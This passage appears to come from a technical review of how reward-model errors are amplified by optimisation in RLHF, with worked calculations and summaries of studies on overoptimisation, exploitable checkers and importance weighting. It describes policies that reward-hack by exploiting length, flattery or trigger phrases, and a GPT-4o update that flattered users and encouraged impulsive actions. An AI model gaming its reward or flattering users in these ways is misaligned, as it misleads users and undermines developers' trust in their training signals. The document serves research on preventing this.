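### How selection multiplies a rare flaw

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses contain a flaw, and the reward model scores those responses above all others. The system then returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the n has the flaw, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

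| Responses to choose from | Chance of returning a flawed one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

An auditor who read a large sample of ordinary responses would have reported that 1% of them were flawed. The reward model's accuracy would also have been high. Only 2% of random pairs include a flawed response, so a model that ranked all the remaining pairs correctly would be right on at least 98% of random pairs.

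Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The policy initially produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the worst response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table uses the idealised e^(βr) solution described earlier, where a larger β means stronger optimisation.

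| β | Share of the worst response | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

True quality initially rises because the policy moves from the second response to the first, then falls once the policy shifts to the worst response. The average reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the policy was steadily improving.

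### From Atari to scaling laws

Researchers saw this pattern in video games before they measured it in language models. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine games with a reward model fitted to comparisons between short clips of play. In most runs, a program with access to the game's true reward supplied the comparisons and kept labelling new clips as the agent improved.

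The researchers then froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning. The new agents had found behaviour that the frozen model scored too highly, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model defined the true reward and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both scores. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two (a standard measure of the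 difference between probability distributions). The gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the one in the table above. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

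Every label in this experiment was correct, because labels were assigned by which response the gold model scored higher. The decline came entirely from what the proxies had failed to learn from those labels, so cleaning the labels would not have prevented it. Gao and colleagues point out that real feedback adds a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Systematic rater errors belong to this second source, which the experiment did not measure.

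They also explain why independent noise in the reward is less dangerous. If the proxy equals the true reward plus unrelated, normally distributed noise, and the true reward is also normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings an average of

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

points of true reward. When the noise has half the variance of the true reward, this is 0.67. The gain is smaller than the proxy suggests, but it never turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may really be better across the training data, and the proxy then goes on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

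### What later work confirmed and revised

The pattern extends to methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so correcting one known bias does not always prevent overoptimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that overoptimisation persists across RLHF, DPO and selection among finished outputs.

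Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that relationship held exactly, the 500-fold increase in data across that range would raise the best score by only about 40%. The trend held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

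That noise made errors more likely when two responses were close in quality, but it did not favour length, flattery or any other property. The result therefore supports only the claim that random errors can be tolerated. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted finished responses instead of training a policy, and they left tests with human preferences to future work.

However, the true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant gives every response the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so selection can't exploit the error. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

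The true reward may also hardly change. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero, with no clear peak at which a developer could have stopped training. The model kept increasing the rewarded features until its responses reached the length limit.

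### Why a low average error is not a guarantee

The central result of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2024) is that a reward model's low error on the training data does not guarantee that optimising it will produce a good policy. A short calculation shows how this can happen and which conditions matter.

Let ε be the reward model's average absolute error over the data, and let a particular kind of response make up a share s of the data. Even if all the error falls on that kind of response, the average is only s times the error there. The error on those responses can therefore be as large as

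ε / s.

If the average error is 0.01 points, a kind of response that makes up half the data can be wrong by at most 0.02 points on average, while one that makes up a thousandth of the data can be wrong by as much as 10. This average is calculated over the mixture of responses in the dataset, and optimisation changes that mixture.

If the data cover every response the policy might produce, a low enough average error rules out a bad outcome, but how low it must be depends on how often the rarest of those responses appears in the data. For any fixed average error, however small, some dataset will contain too few examples of a bad response to rule out a large error on it. Language models can write an enormous number of different responses, so no realistic dataset covers them all evenly.

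A penalty for moving away from the starting policy helps only if it is strong enough. Suppose a bad response has a starting probability of 0.1% and a reward one point above everything else. In the idealised solution, its probability rises to 13% when β is 5 and to 96% when β is 10, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Another option is to train the policy on a pessimistic estimate of the reward, which marks down responses that the data cover poorly. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that, for rewards with a simple linear form and data with adequate coverage, this can succeed where training on the ordinary fitted reward fails.

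### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Coverage describes where large errors can go undetected. To find out which of these errors affect training, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which responses gain probability under policy gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models.

In the simplest version of their model, each response has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. During training, the logit of response y changes at the rate

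π(y) × [r(y) − V],

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's current average reward. A response gains ground only if its reward is above average, and it gains slowly if the policy rarely produces it. For example, a response with a probability of 50% and a reward 0.1 above average gains 50 times as fast as one with a probability of 0.1% and a reward a full point above average.

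From this formula, Shang and colleagues derive five kinds of reward error.

| Reward error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful: the policy may settle on the bad response |
| A bad response that is likelier than the best one gets a middling reward | Harmful: the policy may stall on it for a long time |
| A response gets a wrong reward that is still below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, unless it is the best response |
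| A very improbable response gets a wrong reward | Benign for a limited training time |
| A mediocre response that is likelier than the best one gets a low reward | Can be beneficial: the policy avoids stalling on it |

Some reward errors can speed up training. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre response that the policy was initially more likely to produce had 0.8, and all the others had −1. A policy trained on these correct rewards concentrated its probability on the mediocre response and stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave that response −1 as well, the policy moved straight to the best one. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response starts out rare enough.

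The fourth row is consistent with the best-of-100 calculation, in which a rare flaw took over, because the two involve different amounts of optimisation. The proof guarantees that an error on improbable responses stays harmless only up to a chosen training time, and the maximum starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that time grows. A flaw that is rare in any one response can also appear many times over a whole run. If a policy writes eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts, a flaw with a probability of 0.1% will appear about 80 times, and training can reinforce it each time.

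The theory assumes a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients, so Shang and colleagues also tested it on real language models. They trained four models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as a substitute for the true reward, and checked whether a reward model's accuracy predicted how much the policy improved. Their adjusted accuracy measure does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the inferior responses all score below the policy's average, since such responses should not become more likely. It usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce did not consistently improve the predictions.

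The classification explains how individual errors act, but nobody can yet use it to reliably predict which reward model will train the better policy.

### Lessons from automatic checkers

Experiments with automatic checkers offer a cleaner test, because researchers can plant an error and know the true reward exactly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or an AI judge marks each answer right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a checker's error depends less on how often the error occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

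If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, regardless of what the answers contain, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − a − b.

With 20% errors in each direction, J is 0.6, so the policy still learns in the right direction, only more slowly. In one study, a Qwen model trained with reversed rewards for 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% errors, and random errors can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

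Errors that depend on content but give the policy no usable advantage behave much like noise. In another study, weak software tests accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on new problems. The share of programs wrongly accepted did not grow over 800 training steps.

Exploitable errors can limit a model's accuracy or destroy it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small language models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was a polite opening, the models used it and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy levelled off too low because once nearly every answer earned the full reward, there was little left to learn from. When the word was associated with writing code, the models switched to code-like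 answers with arbitrary results. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64% for the first word and under 1% for the second, compared with 86% for an accurate checker.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how far above or below average the true reward was for responses containing a trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases.

| Trigger at the start of training | Responses with the trigger are better than average | Responses with the trigger are worse than average |
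|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Accuracy levels off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | The trigger may spread, and accuracy levels off | The trigger usually fades away |

Rare, harmful flaws could still cause failures under a reward model, despite the result in the bottom right cell. This checker gave only 0 or 1, so a wrong answer with the trigger could never earn more than a correct one. A reward model can score the flaw above every honest answer, and the flaw then keeps an advantage even when the policy can already do the task well. The candidate phrases also started out in 5% to 15% of responses, so "rare" here is far more common than in the earlier examples.

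The size of the error region predicted results equally poorly. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct number on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made strictly fewer errors at the start, but it produced worse results. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided checker systematically pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

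Wrongly rejecting good answers did less damage. When a checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. Such a recovery requires another way to earn the reward. If a checker rejects every good answer on a subject, the model has nothing to learn from on that subject.

Overall accuracy is still somewhat useful as a coarse screen. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with 92% or more improved it. These figures come from one set of judges and tasks, so they are not general thresholds. But elsewhere, a checker that was far more accurate than its rival on fixed examples improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points, and a less accurate judge produced better policies than specialised reward models did.

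Whether a policy exploits an error also depends partly on chance. In ten training runs that used the same exploitable judge and differed only in their random seed, five collapsed. In a different study, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. A single run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a policy can't learn to exploit an error.

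Gupta and Joshi mostly leave out reward models learned from preferences, and of the 46 studies they cover that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Applying their conclusion to human feedback is therefore an inference, although that inference fits both the theory and the overoptimisation curves.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-documented production case involves an exploitable error of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

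The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable responses. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment and gives no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, such as those to the model's use of memory.

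Invented numbers show how adding a signal could reverse a preference without a single label changing. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above an agreeable one, and user ratings score the agreeable answer 1 point above the honest one. If the ratings have a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer leads by

0.5(1 − w) − w.

It leads by 0.35 points at a weight of 10% and trails by 0.1 at 40%. The order reverses when the weight w passes one third. Each signal could look reasonable when tested separately, and OpenAI says the changes had looked beneficial individually.

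Several checks failed to stop OpenAI from releasing the update. Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for deployment tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial shared a bias with the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals and later called that the wrong decision.

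### Ranking errors by gain and reach

The idealised solution for the trained policy leads to a rule for deciding which errors to treat first. Suppose a flaw has a starting probability p, and flawed responses score Δ points higher than the others. After training,

log-odds of the flaw = ln[p / (1 − p)] + βΔ.

How common a flaw becomes after optimisation depends on its reward gain Δ multiplied by the optimisation strength β, but only on the logarithm of its starting probability. When β is 10, a flaw that starts out ten times rarer needs only about 0.23 more points of reward to end up equally common. The number of wrong labels behind the flaw matters only through its effect on Δ.

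The next table applies the formula to four invented flaws, again with β at 10.

| Flaw | Share of responses before training | Reward lead | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild padding | 30% | +0.05 | 41% |
| Factual slips that the reward model overrates but still scores below correct answers | 20% | −0.3 | 1% |
| Endorsing the user's mistaken belief | 1% | +0.8 | 97% |
| A bizarre string of text | One in a billion | +1.5 | 0.3% |

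Padding is the most frequent error and endorsement the third most frequent, but optimisation makes endorsement by far the largest problem. It almost removes the factual slips, even though the reward model overrates them.

The last row shows why the rule needs a separate judgement about whether the policy can reach a flaw during training. At a β of 20, the formula predicts that the policy would write only the bizarre string. But real training can reinforce only what the policy writes, and it would probably never write that string. Length and flattery are much easier to reach, because a policy can get there in small steps, each earning a little more reward than the last. A flaw is harder to find if it needs several unlikely changes at once and earns no reward until all of them are in place.

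An auditor should rank known errors by how much extra reward they give and how easily the policy can learn to exploit them, and then consider how much harm they do. Tests that change a single property, such as adding filler to a response and scoring it again, measure the extra reward. Sampling from the policy shows how often its responses already have the rewarded flaw and whether milder versions also earn extra reward.

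Before reinforcement learning begins, best-of-n sampling can reveal exploitable errors that nobody has identified. The policy generates 100 responses to each of 200 prompts. For each prompt, careful raters judge the top-scoring response and one chosen at random, so they read only 400 responses in total. If 1% of the random responses are flawed but 63% of the top-scoring ones are, the reward model has an exploitable error. Passing this test is weaker evidence that the reward model has no such error, because reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further than choosing the best of 100 does, and a flaw with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear for only about two of the 200 prompts.

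The rule also changes how to judge a cleaned dataset. In the earlier filtering example, 440 of the 520 wrong labels that survived the filter favoured longer answers. The other 80 were random slips, which training can largely tolerate. The auditor should spend the remaining budget on the 440, because every policy can produce longer answers.

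## Whether reweighting stays sound when the reward is optimised

Engineers usually choose example weights before the policy starts training, based on the responses in the preference dataset. Training then changes what the policy writes. If most of the labelled answers have 100 or 200 words and the trained policy writes 300, weights that made the reward model accurate on the old answers may barely improve its accuracy on the new ones. Importance weighting, the standard statistical remedy, recalculates the weights as the policy changes so that the old data resemble the policy's current responses.

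### Weighting old data towards the current policy

Let π₁ be the policy that produced the labelled responses and πᵢ the current policy. The reward model should have a low average loss on pairs from πᵢ, but all the labelled pairs come from π₁. The importance weight of a response y is w(y) = πᵢ(y) / π₁(y). With these weights, the average of any quantity f over the old responses equals its average over the new ones:

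Σ π₁(y) × [πᵢ(y) / π₁(y)] × f(y) = Σ πᵢ(y) × f(y).

A preference pair contains two responses sampled independently, so its weight is the product of their weights. The importance-weighted reward loss is the average over the original pairs of

w(A) × w(B) × [−ln σ(g)],

where g is the reward gap. If both responses have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times. The label does not affect the weight. The same raters would make the same choice whichever policy wrote the responses, so the probability of that choice cancels.

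### When the weights help

Suppose a reward model can score responses only by length, and each extra 100 words must change the score by the same amount. Careful judges think 200 words is about right.

| Pair | Share of pairs, original policy | Share of pairs, current policy | Careful judges who prefer the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| 200 and 300 words | 10% | 90% | 20% |

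The model fitted to the original pairs predicts that judges choose the longer answer 74% of the time, so it adds 1.05 points per 100 words. That rule works for the original policy, but it keeps rewarding extra length after answers become too long. Weighting the first row by 1/9 and the second by 9 turns the old shares into the new ones. With these weights, the prediction falls to 26%, and the model subtracts 1.05 points for each extra 100 words.

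A more flexible reward model could give 200 words the highest score and fit both rows without weights. Weighting would then correct nothing, but it would still reduce the effective sample size. That size is (Σw)² / Σw², so 1,000 of these weighted pairs carry only as much information as 123 equally weighted ones.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this contrast in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*. If the model can represent the true relationship, no method beats unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor, and weighting needs more data. Weighted fitting can be the best choice when the model can't represent that relationship. Both results assume that the labelling rule stays the same when the inputs change.

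Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models come close to the first case. Their theorem also requires a loss with a single minimum and enough data, so it does not settle the question for neural networks. But a network flexible enough to fit every label may be unaffected by the weights anyway. Byrd and Lipton trained image classifiers with 17 different weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. After 1,000 passes through the data, on average 82% of the 17 classifiers agreed on a test image's label. Models that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time, although a majority vote over nine seeds raised the first figure. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal explanation. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication,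 reached similar conclusions.

This matters less for reward models, which are usually trained for a single pass over the data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that their test loss can rise after the first pass.

### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ordinary RLHF is inconsistent, meaning that it may not reach the right answer even with unlimited data. As the dataset grows, the reward model approaches its network's best approximation of human preferences on responses from the initial policy, π₁, but policy training needs the best approximation on responses from the current policy, πᵢ. If the network cannot represent human preferences exactly, these approximations generally differ after the first policy update. The reward model's loss on current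 responses then stays higher than necessary, and the policy follows the wrong gradient.

Importance weighting removes this source of inconsistency. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, as the number of pairs N grows, the weighted reward model's loss on current responses approaches the lowest loss its network can achieve. Part of their bound is proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest weight, so doubling W requires four times as many pairs for the same guarantee. They add that a corrected reward model does not guarantee an optimal policy.

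In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update, which would take too much compute. The practical method trains the policy for k updates, calculates new weights, retrains the reward model on the original labels, then resumes training the policy. It repeats this for m rounds, each lasting 100,000 generated responses in the main experiments. At the start of each new round, it also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, and resets the optimiser and the value network, which predicts expected reward.

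A toy experiment used two-dimensional actions, a wavy reward function and a reward model with four hidden units. Ordinary training stalled, while reweighted training came close to the best policy in three rounds. A network that small can't fit the reward everywhere, so in theory reweighting should help.

The language experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot answers. A large "gold" reward model labelled 278,496 pairs and later judged the trained policies against reference responses. The main baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the related algorithm GRPO for the largest policy. The other baselines were DPO, its weighted version WPO, and RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on current responses with synthetic labels. The table gives win rates for policies built on the Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models.

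| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chatbot, Pythia 1B | Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 39.3% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 76.1% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 77.1% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO or GRPO | 62.9% | 80.5% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
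| RLP-SPG | 57.1% | 72.8% | – | – | 23.6% | 60.8% |
| Corrected, 2 rounds | 71.4% | 87.7% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| Corrected, 3 rounds | 73.6% | 89.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

The three-round version beat every baseline in all six columns. The gains were largest for summaries, while for the chatbots the gain over PPO was only about three points. Only the first column is averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 points for the three-round version and 2.7 for PPO. The 28-point lead for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects a weak PPO run, which lost to DPO by 17 points.

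The advantage did not depend on the gold model. When GPT-4.1 nano both provided the training labels and judged the final comparisons, PPO won 57.0% of them and the three-round version won 70.4%. In a single-seed test on summaries, the win rate rose to 74.4% after four rounds and 74.9% after five, so gains were levelling off.

### What produced the gain

Ackermann and colleagues also tested some parts of the method separately, using Pythia 1B, summaries and one random seed.

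| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, 2 rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, 3 rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without retraining the reward model gave 7.9 of the 9 points that the two-round method gained. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. Weakening the KL penalty also improved PPO, though it did not match the full method.

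The weights were almost equal. To limit their variance, Ackermann and colleagues divided the current policy's probability by a mixture of 90% of the old probability and 10% of the current one, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raised the ratio to the power of 0.001. With these settings, the largest possible weight works out to 10^0.001, or about 1.002, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of about 0.986.

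Without the mixture, exponents up to 30 times larger also beat PPO, but the win rate did not rise or fall consistently with the exponent. More frequent retraining gave worse results, although the theory calls for retraining after every update. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the value network needs time to recover after each reset.

None of the reported ablations retrains the reward model without importance weights. Retraining alone could help, because a retrained model may make different mistakes, even on the same data, and so stop rewarding some of the flaws the policy has learned to exploit. The experiments therefore support the whole procedure much more strongly than they support importance weighting.

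### How much data the weights leave

The following calculation, which is not from Ackermann and colleagues, uses best-of-n sampling to show why the weights needed so much flattening. It treats the current policy as equivalent to choosing the highest-scoring of n responses from the original policy.

Let u be a response's rank in the original distribution, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For the best of n to have rank u, one response must have that rank and the other n − 1 must fall below it, so the importance weight is nu^(n−1). These weights average 1, and their squares average n² / (2n − 1). In a large sample, the effective share of the data is one divided by the average squared weight:

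effective share of single responses = (2n − 1) / n².

Each pair contains two independent responses, so the effective share of pairs is the square of the share for single responses. The last column starts from 15,000 pairs, the size of the datasets in the influence-score experiments.

| n | Effective share of responses | Effective share of pairs | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 15,000 |
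| 4 | 44% | 19% | 2,870 |
| 16 | 12% | 1.5% | 220 |
| 64 | 3.1% | 0.10% | 14 |

Ackermann and colleagues' larger dataset would shrink to about 270 effective pairs at n = 64. Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further than best-of-64, which has a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the original policy. The divergences plotted in their experiments run into the tens. The effective share of pairs cannot exceed e^(−2 × KL), which is about two in a billion at a divergence of 10, so full weights would have left them with less than one effective pair.

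Flattening the weights keeps more data because it targets a policy closer to the original. Raising best-of-n weights to the power η turns them into the weights for best-of-[1 + η(n − 1)]. With n = 16, an exponent of 0.5 targets best-of-8.5 and leaves about 740 effective pairs. With n = 64, an exponent of 0.001 targets best-of-1.06, so the correction almost disappears.

Leaving the data unweighted has a related cost. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider how far a reward model's average score for a policy's responses can be from the true average. Their upper limit is

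C × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution),

where C² is the average squared importance weight. For best-of-64, C is 5.7. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the typical training error is 0.1, the limit on the average error is 0.57. The quantity that makes weighted fitting noisy therefore also weakens the guarantee for unweighted fitting. This is a worst-case limit, and developers usually can't calculate it because preference labels do not reveal the true reward.

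### Coverage, known probabilities and correct labels

Importance weighting works only if the old data covers the new outputs, the engineer can estimate the weights, and the labels are right.

Coverage is easy to satisfy in theory because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible response some probability, so the ratio always exists. But a finite dataset can still contain no example of what the policy now writes. If one original response in 100,000 has a certain flaw, there is a 74% chance that 15,000 pairs contain no example of it, and weighting can't add one. Tang and colleagues' bound also requires a finite average squared weight, and it gets weaker if users' prompts differ from the labelled ones.

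Computing the weights requires the original policy's probability for every response, which Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. A developer who generated the data with a known model can calculate these probabilities, but the requirement is a problem for anyone using public preference data with responses from unidentified models.

WPO avoids the problem by weighting each response by its current probability alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that this adjustment is correct only if the original policy gave all responses the same probability. In their results table, WPO beat DPO in only three of six settings, though they describe the improvement as consistent.

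Another option is to estimate the ratio with a classifier. For reinforcement learning tasks outside language, *SAMBO-RL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains one to distinguish the current policy's actions from those in the dataset. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both and gives an action a probability c of being current, the estimated ratio is c / (1 − c). This works best when the two sets of actions overlap, because estimating a ratio of a million requires the classifier to distinguish a probability of 99.9999% from certainty. Long responses routinely produce more extreme ratios.

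When feedback has systematic errors, the most serious condition is that the labels must be correct. The raters' choice probabilities cancel from the weight, so importance weighting makes the reward model fit what the raters would say about the current responses. If the raters would misjudge those responses, the reward model learns their errors.

In the length example, suppose raters still judge the first row correctly, but length bias makes them prefer 300 words to 200 in 56% of comparisons, when careful judges would do so in only 20%. The unweighted model predicts a preference for the longer answer 78% of the time. Weighting lowers this to 58%, but each extra 100 words still adds 0.34 points to the reward. As the policy moves entirely to the second row, the prediction approaches the biased raters' 56%, not the careful judges' 20%.

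The same weights would have reversed the reward for length and stopped the drift if the labels had been correct, but with biased labels they focus training on the comparisons that the raters get wrong. Ackermann and colleagues' main experiments can't show this failure, because the gold model that judges the result also labels every pair by its own scores.

A flawed reward can also distort the choice of weights. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study data weighted towards high-reward responses, which are the ones a well-trained policy should produce. Because the true reward is unknown, in practice the weights have to come from an existing proxy. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that errors in the proxy add factors to the bound on the final policy's performance, and that these factors narrow the range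 of optimisation strengths the bound covers. This suggests caution about using a suspect reward model to weight the training data for its successor, although a weaker bound does not prove that the policy gets worse.

### How each repair performs under optimisation

A repair can raise a reward model's accuracy without improving the policy trained on it. The table gives policy results where the named studies measured them.

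| Repair | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Lin and colleagues: policy win rate rose from 64.3% to 75.0%, against 68.8% for the best random subset | The effect on known biases fluctuated |
| Noise-corrected loss | *CleanRM*: policy's HarmBench score rose from 0.67 to 0.79 | The planted errors were not a recognisable human bias |
| Confidence weights | Wang and colleagues: more stable training and a better policy. Bukharin and colleagues: better results on robot tasks, including with "myopic" raters | The language tests included no planted bias |
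| Group-robust weights | Jo and colleagues: classifier accuracy only | Whether the benefit carries over to a trained policy |
| Importance weights | Ackermann and colleagues: policy win rate rose from 62.9% to 73.6% | The new KL reference may explain most of the gain, and the labels were correct by construction |

Filtering has a clear potential benefit when errors are random. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one policy against a reward model fitted to clean labels, and another against a reward model fitted to data with 30% of labels flipped at random. The first policy won 74.3% of comparisons and the second 48.7%. The second policy's gold score also fell late in training, so random errors are more harmful in practice than the simple theory suggests. A perfect filter might recover much of the difference in win rate, but the experiment did not test one.

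Many filtering results cover only the labels or the reward model, not a policy trained with that reward. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models together to decide which labels to keep and which to flip. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. By the earlier rule, flipping the flipped pairs gives a lower error rate than removing them. The paper concludes that the filter reduces systematic bias, but agreement with people can't show this if the people share the bias.

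Gains in accuracy also depend on the dataset. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that filtering raised a reward model's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4% on data from Quora, but only from 84.4% to 84.9% on data from StackExchange. Most of the gains Yeh and Li measured in trained language models came from methods without a separate reward model.

One advantage of filtering under optimisation is that a removed label stays removed however far the policy moves. However, the filter in the earlier example also removed half of the correct labels for concise answers, and the policy can move into the region where those labels are missing.

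A noise-corrected loss is the only repair in the table designed to recover the correct preference when most labels for some kind of comparison are wrong. But the error rates that *CleanRM* estimates from trusted examples apply to the original responses. If raters wrongly prefer 300 words to 200 in 60% of cases, their error rate for 1,000-word answers could be different, and the correction would then need new trusted examples. With accurate error rates, an engineer could multiply the corrected loss by importance weights to target the right preferences on current responses, but combining the two corrections would compound their variance.

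Confidence weights suit scattered mistakes, and a related method from Pan and colleagues, which leaves out labels that fit badly, made trained policies slightly safer. The robot experiments are the best evidence that such methods can also work when the errors are systematic. But if the reward model already scores longer answers higher, confidence weighting suppresses the labels that correctly favour shorter ones, before the policy begins to exploit the bias.

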